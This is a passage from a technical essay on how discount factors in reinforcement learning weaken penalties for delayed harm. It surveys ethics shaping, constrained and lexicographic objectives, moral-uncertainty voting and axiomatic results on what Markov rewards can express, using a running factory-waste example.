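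A larger penalty can offset the discount on a harm at one delay, as seen from one moment. It can't do so for all delays at once, because the discount changes the relative weight of near and distant harms and the size of the penalty does not. A designer therefore can't treat γ as a purely technical setting and express every ethical judgment through the penalties.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

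Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward function the agent is maximising. Researchers use it to learn what people want when a reward function is too difficult to write by hand. The inference depends on an assumed discount factor. Because different combinations of penalty and discount factor can produce the same behaviour, assuming the wrong discount factor can lead to a wrong estimate of the penalty.

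Suppose an observer sees the factory treat its waste and knows that dumping it would have gained 1. She can conclude only that the harm is at least the break-even harm, which is 2.72 if she assumes γ = 0.999 and 23,164 if she assumes γ = 0.99. If the factory had dumped the waste, either indifference to the river or a low γ could have explained the choice.

Even unlimited data on an agent's behaviour do not fully determine its reward function. Skalse and Abate study what an observer could learn from such data under several models of behaviour, including an optimal agent and a Boltzmann-rational agent. The Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where β sets how strongly it favours better actions. Its mistakes are informative because it makes serious ones less often than minor ones. If the observer knows the true γ and the true transition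 probabilities, this agent reveals its reward up to potential-based shaping and the movement of reward between next states, which is enough to recover its entire ranking of policies. An optimal agent reveals which policies are best but, in all except the very smallest environments, not how it ranks the rest.

All this assumes that the observer uses the right γ. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational factory has β = 1, γ = 0.999 and a harm of 5. It dumps the waste about 30% of the time, and from this rate an observer can calculate that the discounted harm is 1.84. She recovers the harm of 5 if she uses the right γ, but gets about 42,600 if she assumes that γ is 0.99. She cannot tell from the data that her values are wrong, because the data determine only the product γ¹⁰⁰⁰ × H.

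She can't also infer γ from behaviour in one environment if she allows any reward function. For every γ below 1, Pitis's formula gives a reward under which the observed best policy is optimal, and the same construction works for a Boltzmann-rational agent if one uses its Q-values in place of U*. She could make progress by assuming something about the reward. Suppose she also sees how the factory reacts to the same harm when it comes after 500 steps, and finds a discounted harm of 3.03. If she assumes the harm is equally bad at both times, the ratio of 1.84 to 3.03 equals γ⁵⁰⁰, which gives γ = 0.999. But whether the factory's owner sees the harm that way may be what she wanted to find out.

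Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in γ removes any useful guarantee. In a simple three-state example of theirs, the agent can go straight from s₀ to s₂ or make a detour through s₁. Suppose the first leg of the detour has reward −1 and all other rewards are 0, so the direct route is better. Adding 1,980 to the reward for the first leg and subtracting 2,000 from the reward for the second is potential-based shaping at γ = 0.99. The detour is still worth −1, so an observer could not detect the change from any behaviour at that γ. At γ = 0.989 the detour is worth 1,979 − 1,978 = 1, and the agent takes it. An observer who learned the modified reward function from an agent with γ = 0.99 and gave it to one with γ = 0.989 would get the wrong behaviour.

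Their general theorems use a distance between reward functions that is 0 when two of them rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they are exact opposites. If someone infers a reward at one γ and uses it at another, the candidates that fit the data equally well always include some at distance 1 from each other. If the observer assumes the wrong γ during the inference, no bound on the error below 0.5 holds, and two reward functions at distance 0.5 are almost unrelated. Both results apply in any environment where actions make a difference, however close the two discount factors are.

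These are worst cases, and the example relies on rewards of about 2,000 that almost cancel, in a problem where the real stakes are 1. A method biased towards small or simple rewards would be unlikely to infer them. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors, but a less wrong one led to smaller errors. With long delays, though, large errors can arise without contrived rewards. Mistaking a discount factor of 0.999 for 0.99 inflates the inferred harm about 8,500-fold in the plain waste example. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and that it can be hard to establish afterwards which value produced a policy.

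People's preferences may be harder to infer from their behaviour, because much behavioural research suggests that people do not discount by a constant factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* shows that for such agents, even unlimited observation of their behaviour is in general not enough to identify the policy that best serves their preferences.

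## Ways to write a moral concern into the objective

A larger penalty corrects the factory's decision at one delay and distorts it at others. Pitis's reward is right at every delay, but the designer has to calculate the consequences in advance. Researchers who want an agent to behave ethically have also tried learning penalties from human behaviour, counting the welfare of others, giving ethics a separate score, limiting the total harm and putting safety ahead of every other goal. These designs can differ greatly in how they treat a harm at step 1,000.

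Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed research published before January 2024. They list 22 papers that change the reward function and eight that change the policy. By method, 14 papers use ordinary reinforcement learning, 13 use several reward functions at once, seven infer a reward from behaviour, and three use constraints or related safety methods. The review gives its total as 62 papers in one place and 48 in another, so these counts do not give reliable percentages. Few research groups tested their agents on the same problems, and most compared them only with agents that had no ethical component. The review does not sort the papers by how they treat delay.

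### Penalties learned from human behaviour

A designer who tries to write a penalty for every kind of wrongdoing will probably forget some. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derive the penalties from records of human behavior. They assume that most people behave ethically whatever their goals, so the records need not come from people doing the agent's task. For example, a supermarket robot could learn from records of people wandering around a shopping district.

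The method estimates how likely a person would be to take each action in a given state, P_H, and compares this with the agent's own probabilities, P_Q. It then adds to the reward for an action:

- −cₙD if the agent is more likely than a person to take the action, and people almost never take it;
- +cₚD if the agent is less likely than a person to take it, and people usually do;
- 0 in all other cases.

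D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P_Q · ln(P_Q / P_H) over all actions. It is 0 when the agent and people behave alike. The designer chooses the strengths cₙ and cₚ. Despite its name, ethics shaping is not potential-based, so it can change the optimal policy, which is what Wu and Lin intend.

In one experiment on ethics shaping, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid to fetch milk, with a reward of 20 for the milk and −1 for every other step. There are 16 babies on the grid, five of them crying, but the reward function does not include them. The simulated people who provide the data avoid stepping on quiet babies and comfort adjacent crying ones, in each case with probability 0.95. There are 48,620 routes that reach the milk in the minimum of 18 steps, so the robot can take the babies into account when choosing among them. With ethics shaping, it comforted more crying babies than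 the simulated people did because it could plan a whole route.

In a driving simulation, the car received a reward of −20 for a collision and 0.5 for driving straight. Ethics shaping made it hit significantly fewer injured cats, with no significant change in reward or collisions over 150 runs. When the task was to pick up elderly people with dementia who were stranded in traffic, the car rescued more of them but received slightly less reward. The ethical effect of an action is immediate in all three experiments, so they do not test delayed harm.

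In principle the method could handle delay well, since the penalty comes at the same time as the action and discounting does not shrink it. Suppose people dump waste 1% of the time and the agent's current policy dumps it 90% of the time. Then D is 3.8, and with cₙ = 1 the penalty outweighs the gain of 1 at any γ. But D measures how unusual the agent's behaviour is, so it would be the same for a harm of 5 million as for a harm of 5. D also shrinks as the agent improves. Once the agent dumps only 10% of the time, D is 0.14, and cₙ would have to be about 7 for the penalty to exceed the gain. If most people dump their waste because they overlook the distant harm, the method adds no penalty and may reward dumping.

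### Counting what happens to others

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, in *Be Considerate*, make the agent's reward depend on how well others can do after it has finished. When the agent reaches a terminal state s′, its reward is

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward. Each V is a possible value function for the others, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficient" α₁ sets how much the agent's own reward counts, and α₂ sets how much the others' returns count, so an agent with α₂ = 0 is entirely selfish. The others can be people or processes such as the climate or a waterway.

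Suppose V is the undiscounted welfare of a town downstream of the factory, both coefficients are 1, and γ = 0.99. If the factory closes one step after the agent chooses whether to dump, the discounted penalty for dumping is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so the agent treats the waste. If the factory closes 500 steps after the choice, the discounted penalty is only 0.03, so the agent dumps. The harm reaches the town at step 1,000 in both cases, but it enters the agent's reward when the factory closes. If V also discounts by 0.99 per step, the harm shrinks to 0.0002 no matter when the factory closes.

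An agent that can choose when to finish therefore has a reason to wait. If keeping the factory open carries no negative reward, waiting 161 steps is enough to bring the penalty below the gain from dumping. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues recognise this incentive and prove that it disappears if γ = 1, every step has a negative reward and the agent can finish from any state. An optimal policy then always finishes, because continuing for ever would make the total reward negatively infinite.

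They also propose variants that replace the average V with either the worst possible V or the expected return of whoever ends up worst off. Another variant caps V(s′) at V(s₀), the starting value, so the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but gains nothing for leaving them better off. None of these variants changes the discounting of the final reward.

### A weight large enough to put ethics first

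In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives several rewards at each step, for example one for profit and one for ethics, so each policy has several returns. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual definition of a clear improvement: one policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In the waste example, dumping has a profit of 1 and an ethical return of −5γ¹⁰⁰⁰, while treating the waste has 0 on both. Neither policy dominates the other, so the designer still has to decide how much ethics counts.

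Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proposed in 2021 to calculate a sufficient weight. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) restates their result: if an ethical policy exists, there is a weight w such that every policy that maximises

profit + w · ethical return

is "ethical-optimal". Such a policy earns the highest profit possible without sacrificing any ethical return. In a finite MDP, the reason is that there are only finitely many deterministic policies. Every policy that falls short of the best ethical return does so by at least some minimum amount, and the extra profit it can earn is limited. A large enough w makes even the smallest ethical shortfall cost more than the largest possible profit.

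The necessary weight depends on which states the guarantee has to cover. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) calculates it for a simulation in which an agent on its way to a goal may have to rescue people from drowning. A weight of 0.53 was enough when the agent always began in the same state, but covering every state required 3.56. The state that needed the highest weight was one where the agent had almost reached its goal and had to turn back. An agent trained with a similar weight also learned that it could delay a rescue as long as it arrived in time.

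For the factory, w must exceed 0.54 at γ = 0.999 and 4,633 at γ = 0.99. The method finds the enlarged penalty automatically, for all states at once rather than for a single decision. But w only sets how much ethics counts relative to profit, and does not change how the ethical return weighs an early harm against a late one. Suppose treating the waste causes a small spill, a harm of 0.01 now. At γ = 0.99, dumping has an ethical return of −0.0002 and treating has −0.01, so dumping counts as the ethical policy, and raising w favours dumping even more. To correct this, the designer has to change how the ethical reward is discounted.

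### A limit on total harm

According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), most reinforcement-learning approaches to value alignment have the agent maximise a nonmoral reward under ethical constraints. One of its examples is a system by Noothigattu and colleagues that learns a constrained policy from demonstrations of good behaviour and uses a separate algorithm to choose at each step between that policy and another. *Metanormative Theory* objects to calling the constrained policy "ethical", because no moral reward function underlies it.

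The standard mathematical form of a constraint is the constrained MDP, which adds a separate cost cₜ for each step. As Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, write it out, the agent has to

maximise E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γ_cᵗcₜ ] ≤ d

The budget d limits the expected total cost, which has its own discount factor, γ_c. A policy may not exceed the budget, no matter how much profit it makes. However, if γ_c is below 1, a cost uses up less of the budget the later it occurs.

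With γ_c = 0.99 and a budget of 0.01, a certain violation with a cost of 1 is forbidden at step 458 but allowed from step 459 on, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. A smaller budget or a higher γ_c only postpones that point:

| Budget | First permitted step, γ_c = 0.99 | γ_c = 0.999 | γ_c = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 2,302 | 23,025 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 4,603 | 46,050 |
| 0.001 | 688 | 6,905 | 69,075 |
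| 0 | Never | Never | Never |

Only a budget of zero forbids the violation no matter when it occurs. For the factory, the harm of 5 has a discounted cost of 0.0002 at γ_c = 0.99, well within a budget of 0.01, so the agent may dump. At γ_c = 0.9999 the cost is 4.52, so the constraint forbids dumping even if the agent discounts its profits with γ = 0.99. The ability to set the two discount factors separately is an advantage over a single reward. If the process ends after a known number of steps, the designer can also set γ_c = 1, and the budget then limits the expected undiscounted cost.

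Designers may prefer to think in terms of a violation rate. If each violation has a cost of 1 and the agent commits p violations per step on average, the discounted total cost is p / (1 − γ_c). A limit of one violation per 10,000 steps therefore becomes a budget of 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01 at γ_c = 0.99. But this conversion works only if the rate is constant. An agent that commits no violations for 917 steps and then one at every step after that also stays within the budget, although its long-run rate is 10,000 times the intended limit.

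The limit also applies to the expected cost, averaged over chance outcomes. With γ_c = 1 and a budget of 0.5, the factory may therefore dump with probability 0.1, since 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Algorithms often enforce the budget through a penalty λ per unit of cost, which they raise while the expected cost is over budget and lower while it is under. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding formula, in which λ cannot fall below 0. When the discounted cost of dumping is 0.0002 and the budget is 0.01, λ falls to 0 and the agent receives no penalty.

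### Constraints on every state and every step

The ordinary constraint also averages over starting states, so safe starts can make up for dangerous ones. Ma and colleagues instead require the expected cost to stay within the budget from every starting state where that is possible. In their emergency braking example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so no policy is safe if an obstacle is closer than that. Their algorithm learns a separate penalty multiplier for each state. In theory, the multiplier grows without limit in states where no safe policy exists, which lets the algorithm identify them.

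This solves the problem of averaging over starting states but not the problem of delay, because the cost from each state is still discounted. Before the factory dumps its waste, the expected cost is 0.0002, which is within the budget of 0.01, so dumping is allowed. Once fewer than 619 steps remain before the harm, the discounted harm exceeds the budget. But if nobody can remove the waste, no policy can then satisfy the constraint, and the rule exempts such states.

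Reachability analysis replaces the sum of costs with the worst moment along the way. A function g(s) measures the safety margin, which is negative in states that count as failures, and a course of events is only as safe as its lowest margin. A failure at step 1,000 then counts as much as one at step 1. Unfortunately, the update for this value is not a contraction over an infinite horizon, so learning algorithms reintroduce a discount factor. Without outside disturbances, the version that Rao and colleagues use becomes, for a given policy,

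V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), E[V(s′)] }

Suppose the margin is −5 when the waste leaks and 1 at all other times. The formula gives dumping a safety value of 1 − 6γ¹⁰⁰⁰. At γ = 0.999 this is −1.2, so dumping correctly counts as unsafe. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.9997, and dumping counts as safe. Rao and colleagues note that the safe set is defined in the limit as γ approaches 1. Their agent learns safety and task performance together, and they report almost no safety violations on simulated control tasks.

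Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, leave discounting out of the constraint. The agent maximises a discounted reward, but its state must be safe at every step, from every permitted starting state. They first identify a small region where a simple controller can keep the system safe for ever. They then extend it to all states from which a learned backup policy can safely return the system to the small region within a fixed time. The agent may take only actions that keep such a return possible, and a final layer of its policy replaces any other action with the nearest permitted one.

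Under such a rule, a factory could not dump its waste, however distant the harm, because it could never afterwards return to a permanently safe state. In simulated tests with a wheeled robot and a quadrotor, the method achieved 100% safety and outperformed the alternatives. But its guarantee requires known, deterministic dynamics, and Yun and colleagues tested systems with at most ten state variables. Whoever certifies which states are safe must also know that the waste will leak.

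### Safety before everything else

A zero risk budget has no solution if every available policy carries some risk. A lexicographic objective still has one, because it chooses the policy with the lowest risk and uses the reward only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive this objective from assumptions about preferences. The agent can compare any two prospects, its preferences are transitive, and they do not change when both prospects are mixed in the same way with a third. Past events do not affect its preferences about what comes next. Among safe outcomes, preferences are continuous, so a large enough gain can make up for a small risk of a worse result. Under the "Safety First" axiom, however, there is one outcome so bad that any chance of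 it, no matter how small, makes a prospect worse than every completely safe one.

These assumptions imply that two numbers are enough to rank policies. The first is the negative of the probability of the unsafe outcome, and the second is based on the expected rewards while the agent remains safe. In the paper's example, an agent in one state gives up a high reward because the path to it is riskier. In another state, both directions are equally risky, so the agent goes for the reward.

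The first number, which measures safety, has no discount factor. If the designer declares the leak an unsafe outcome, dumping scores −1 on safety and treating scores 0, so the agent treats the waste at any γ and any delay. Shakerinava and colleagues also derive a version with the same discount factor for both numbers. If the first number measured discounted harm in this version, the agent would still treat the waste, because dumping would score −0.0002 and treating 0, and any difference in the first number decides the choice. But if treatment caused the small immediate spill, the agent would dump, as it did with a large ethical weight. Strict priority prevents profit from outweighing a late harm, but a smaller, earlier harm can still outweigh it if harms are discounted.

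Under strict priority, the agent will give up any amount of reward to reduce the risk by even one in a billion. Reward affects its choice only when actions are tied on risk, which rarely happens if every action carries a slightly different risk. The two-number version also treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, so a leak that harms one person counts the same as a leak that harms a thousand. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority suits only objectives that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice.

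They also prove that a lexicographic MDP has a single deterministic policy that is optimal from every state, which a constrained MDP may lack. But the proof assumes that the agent discounts every objective, so it does not cover the undiscounted safety number.

### When moral theories disagree

A designer may be unsure which moral theory is right. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each theory its own reward function and a credence, the probability that the theory is correct. Adding up the rewards, weighted by credence, would require a common scale, and it is unclear how many units of utilitarian welfare equal one broken rule. Multiplying one theory's rewards by a million would not change which actions are best under that theory, but it would make the theory dominate the sum.

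Ecoffet and Lehman therefore test two voting methods. In Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory and has a limited budget of votes to cast for or against actions during an episode. The action with the highest total, weighted by credence, wins. Variance voting does not allow tactical voting. It subtracts the average from each theory's Q-values, divides by their typical spread, and adds the results, weighted by credence.

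They compared the methods on grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. When each episode contained only one such decision, Nash voting always followed the theory with the higher credence, whatever X was, because both learners spent their whole budget of votes every time. When an episode contained two decisions and the stakes of the second were unknown, the learners saved some votes, and the stakes began to affect the outcome.

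Another test adds the option of pushing a large man onto the tracks. The scores below are Ecoffet and Lehman's, with X = 10. The last column applies variance voting to this decision alone, with equal credence in both theories:

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Combined vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.49 |
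| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

Variance voting chooses the compromise, which neither theory ranks first. Nash voting almost never chose it in the experiments, because the option ranked first by the theory with the higher credence could win outright.

Under variance voting, adding an option that neither theory would recommend can change the agent's decision. Suppose the agent can either do nothing, which harms ten people, or divert the trolley towards one. With a 60% credence in utilitarianism, it diverts the trolley. If a "doomsday" option is added that scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for the deontological theory, the agent does nothing, because the extreme utilitarian score makes the difference between one victim and ten almost vanish once the scores are scaled. Ecoffet and Lehman link such flaws to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which implies that a deterministic voting method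 cannot always respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless a single theory determines every outcome.

Theories can also differ in how they discount the future. Ecoffet and Lehman allow each theory its own discount factor, although they use γ = 1 in all their experiments, which have short episodes. Suppose one theory does not discount and values dumping the waste at −4, while another uses γ = 0.99 and values it at 0.9998. If their returns are comparable and the designer weights them by credence, a credence of just over 20% in the undiscounted theory makes the agent treat the waste. Variance voting on this decision alone gives each theory one vote for its preferred action and one against the other, so the undiscounted theory needs a credence of more than 50%. Raising the harm from 5 to 5,000 would not lower that threshold, because the discounted harm would be only 0.22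 and the discounting theory would still favor dumping. The size of the harm affects variance voting only if each theory's spread is measured over many decisions, as Ecoffet and Lehman do.

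## Which preferences a reward and a discount factor can express

Constrained MDPs and lexicographic objectives score behaviour with more than one number. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If that is true, a designer never needs the extra numbers, because a suitable reward function exists for every moral concern and the designer only has to find it.

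The hypothesis is true but almost trivial if a goal is just a rule that picks one action in each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a reward of 1 for following the rule and −1 for departing from it makes the rule optimal. With this reward, the factory treats its waste at any γ. But whoever writes the reward must already know the right action in every state. The reward also penalises every mistake equally, so the agent loses no more reward for dumping toxic waste than for wasting paper.

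Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, want the reward function to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones, because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy in a complex environment.

### Four axioms about gambles

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences and ask when a reward can represent them. Someone compares histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and gambles between histories. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice places four conditions on such preferences:

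- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B in the same way with a third gamble C doesn't change which of them she prefers, or whether she is indifferent.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

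Her preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each history, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary.

To turn a utility for a whole history into a reward for each step, one could define the reward as the amount by which the step raises the utility of the history so far. But that amount can depend on everything that happened earlier, so calculating it can require remembering all of it.

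### A fifth axiom for delay

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single transition, here an observation together with an action, and let t·A be the history A with t placed in front of it. The axiom requires that putting t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t). Expressed purely as a preference, she is indifferent between these two gambles:

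- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B with probability γ/(1 + γ);
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A with probability γ/(1 + γ).

If γ = 1, both gambles are fair coin tosses, and she does not mind which of the two histories comes a step later.

Let A be a harm that occurs at once, B an uneventful history, and t a step of waiting. At γ = 0.5, the axiom implies that a two-thirds chance of the harm after one step is as bad as a one-third chance of it now. In general, a certain harm after n steps is as bad as a probability γⁿ of the same harm now. Setting γ to 0.99 therefore makes a certain harm in 1,000 steps only as bad as a 1-in-23,164 chance of that harm now. At γ = 0.999, the equivalent chance is 37%.

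The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a reward r and a factor γ between 0 and 1 exist for each transition such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and the expected value of u ranks all gambles correctly. The proof in one direction takes only a few lines. Give the empty history a utility of 0, and let A be any history h and B the empty one. The two gambles above must have equal expected utility, and multiplying both by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) + 0 = u(t) + γ(t)u(h). Writing r(t) for u(t), the utility of the single transition, gives the formula.

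The preferences determine r except for its scale. This is consistent with potential-based shaping, which changes the rewards without changing the ranking of policies in an endless process, because the preferences here also include comparisons between finite histories that stop at different points. Shaping can change those comparisons.

### A discount that depends on the step

The fifth axiom allows γ(t) to differ between transitions. A constant factor below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and a factor of 1 everywhere gives a plain sum of rewards. A factor of 0 at a transition removes all later rewards from the return, as the end of an episode does. These are all special cases of transition-dependent discounting, which White proposed in 2017 as a way to specify tasks.

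On this account, the discount factor is part of the preference. A person's ranking of the gambles determines the factor for each step, as long as the histories that can follow that step differ in value. If she picks another factor because it makes training easier, the agent maximises an objective that does not match her preferences.

If the discount factor varies between steps, each factor applies to all later rewards, so a designer who uses it to give more weight to harm to the river can also give more weight to profits. Suppose she keeps γ at 0.99 for ordinary steps and sets it to 1 for dumping and for every step while the waste is in the ground. Dumping then has a return of −4, so the agent treats the waste. Now suppose the factory also earns 0.01 in each of the next 1,000 steps, whatever it does with the waste. If it dumps, these profits count in full, and the return is 1 + 10 − 5 = 6.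 If it treats the waste, the agent discounts the profits to about 0.99. The agent now dumps, because dumping makes its future profits count for more.

### The Cliff Example

Pitis shows that some reasonable-looking preferences need a variable discount factor. In his Cliff Example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying forever on the low path has a utility of 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The table shows the utilities when it starts on the middle or high path, where "descend" means going down to the low path without further delay.

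| Starting path | Descend at once | Descend one step later | Stay for ever | Stay for ever, as implied by γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 60 | 50 | −30 |
| Middle | 80 | 70 | 0 | −20 |

In an MDP with these three states and a fixed γ, the first step of delay reduces the return by 10 on either path, the next by 10γ, the one after that by 10γ², and so on. Staying for ever therefore reduces the return by 10 / (1 − γ) in total. At γ = 0.9 that is 100, which gives the last column. This puts the two paths in the wrong order, with staying on the middle path better than staying on the high one. Changing γ doesn't help, because the total reduction is always the same on both paths, so the middle path stays 10 ahead.

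Staying forever lowers the true utility by 20 on the high path and by 80 on the middle path. Solving 10 / (1 − γ) = 20 gives a discount factor of 0.5 for a step along the high path, and solving 10 / (1 − γ) = 80 gives 0.875 for a step along the middle path. With rewards of 25 and 0 for these steps, respectively, these discount factors reproduce all the true utilities.

Pitis argues that such preferences are not irrational, since they satisfy his seven axioms. Four are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Another requires the agent to be indifferent between policies that differ only in situations it never reaches. The remaining two are dynamic consistency and horizon continuity.

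Pitis derives the discount factor from dynamic consistency, the axiom that if an agent prefers one plan to another before it takes an action, it still prefers that plan afterwards. The agent therefore ranks all later plans, and all gambles between them, the same way before and after the action. This means that its utility functions before and after the action can differ only by an added constant and a positive factor. The constant is the reward for the action, and the factor is the action's discount factor. The argument does not require the factor to be equal for all actions or to stay below 1.

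In a variant of the Cliff Example, the agent trips half the time when it tries to stay on the high path, and slides down to the middle one. Pitis gives the attempt a reward of 25 and a factor of 1.2. If the agent heads for the low path after tripping, which is worth 80, the utility U of trying to stay high satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80)

so U = 182.5. The utility is finite because the agent is certain to trip eventually. Meyer and Epstein had earlier derived an upper limit of 1 by assuming that every conceivable sequence has a bounded utility, including the same action repeated for ever. Pitis replies that an agent needs no preferences about sequences that cannot occur, just as a chess program need not evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move every turn.

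Horizon continuity matters more for distant harm. It requires that if the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows. Pitis calls this a mild form of impatience. Someone who thinks that dumping is equally bad whenever it happens violates this axiom. For her, never dumping is worth 0, but waiting n steps and then dumping is worth −4 for every n, so the utility doesn't approach 0. Pitis's axioms therefore rule out her impartiality about timing by assumption in an endless process. If the process always ends, γ = 1 satisfies them.

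### How much each assumption adds

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a formula similar to Pitis's by adding only one axiom to the four. This axiom, memorylessness, requires that the past does not affect how the agent compares possible futures. It implies that each transition has a reward and a positive multiplier for everything afterwards. To get a plain sum of rewards, they need a stronger axiom, additivity. It implies that if one part of a history is fixed, the agent can choose the best version of another part without considering the fixed part.

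| Work | What the preferences compare | Addition to the four axioms | Resulting factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | A starting state and a policy | Indifference to unreachable situations, dynamic consistency and horizon continuity | Any positive number, with discounting in the long run |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Finite histories | Memorylessness | Any positive number |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Finite histories | Additivity | 1 |
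| Bowling and colleagues | Finite histories | Temporal γ-indifference | 0 to 1 |

Pitis also assumes that preferences do not depend on time or earlier history. None of these sets of axioms implies a constant γ below 1, the usual choice in reinforcement learning. Someone who wants one has to assume separately that every step has the same factor.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider agents that care only about where they end up, as in chess. The utility of a history is then the potential of its last state minus that of its first. Such an agent values a river that was poisoned and has recovered as much as one that was never poisoned, if the two final states are the same.

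### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel and colleagues examine the hypothesis from the point of view of a designer, who may describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of histories of a fixed length. They prove that for each kind of description, there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

One of their examples is the instruction "always move in the same direction", which allows going always left or always right but forbids mixing them. Suppose the agent alternates between rooms 1 and 2 whatever it does, and can press a left or a right button in each room. Alice accepts only "left in both" and "right in both". "Left in both" beats "left in room 1, right in room 2" only if pressing left in room 2 has a higher reward than pressing right. "Right in both" beats "right in room 1, left in room 2" only if pressing right in room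 2 has the higher reward. No reward function can satisfy both conditions, whatever γ is.

The difficulty also affects duties that set a minimum. Suppose two kinds of waste arrive in turn, and the factory must treat at least one of them. If treating both is exactly as good as treating only one, whichever one it is, then treating either kind makes no difference to the total reward, and treating neither is just as good. A reward for each treated load ranks treating neither last, but it also leads the agent to treat both, which is more than the duty requires.

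For many tasks a suitable reward function exists, and Abel and colleagues give algorithms that find one. For a given policy, the algorithms calculate how often it takes each action in each state, discounting later visits. The policy's return is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward, so "this policy is better than that one" becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming then finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare them with the policies that differ from one of them in a single action. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but the algorithms require the transition probabilities. Even if a task has a suitable reward function in each of two environments, no single reward function may work in both.

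Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting in small random environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. So inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived examples, although random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people want done.

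Bowling and colleagues trace the two-room problem to their fifth axiom. After going left, Alice prefers left, and after going right, she prefers right, so the past changes how she compares futures. In another kind of counterexample, policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. They produce identical histories, so no reward can distinguish them. A reward therefore cannot express a judgment of character based on what a person would do in situations that never arise.

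### Several goals, risk and what remains possible

Skalse and Abate prove that if a single reward function ranks all policies the same way as an objective built from several rewards, then so does a weighted sum of those rewards. All the rewards must share the same γ. Therefore, except in special cases, no single reward can reproduce the ranking given by strict priority, a threshold, or the rule of making the worst-off party as well off as possible. Giving the ethical reward a large enough weight can still make the right policy optimal, but it cannot reproduce the whole ranking. The result resembles a theorem of Harsanyi's, which shows that under certain conditions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

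Skalse and Abate also show that a reward function cannot express the usual forms of risk aversion. Someone may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has an expected return of 5.5. Economists model this with a utility that rises more slowly as the total return grows. But for γ of at least 0.5, if two reward functions rank every conceivable history alike, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other, so changing the reward function cannot produce such a utility. A designer can give a single disaster an extra-large penalty but can't, in general, make the tenth small harm count for more than the first, because the reward for the tenth would have to depend on the nine before it. There are exceptions in particular environments, such as those where every history leads to its own separate state.

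Modal tasks concern what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. One example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". A reward function can express this requirement for any one known environment, but the designer has to work out from which states a return is possible. No single reward function expresses this requirement in every environment. A factory that must never do anything irreversible poses the same problem, because the designer can penalise dumping waste only if she already knows that nobody can remove it.

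### Moral preferences against the axioms

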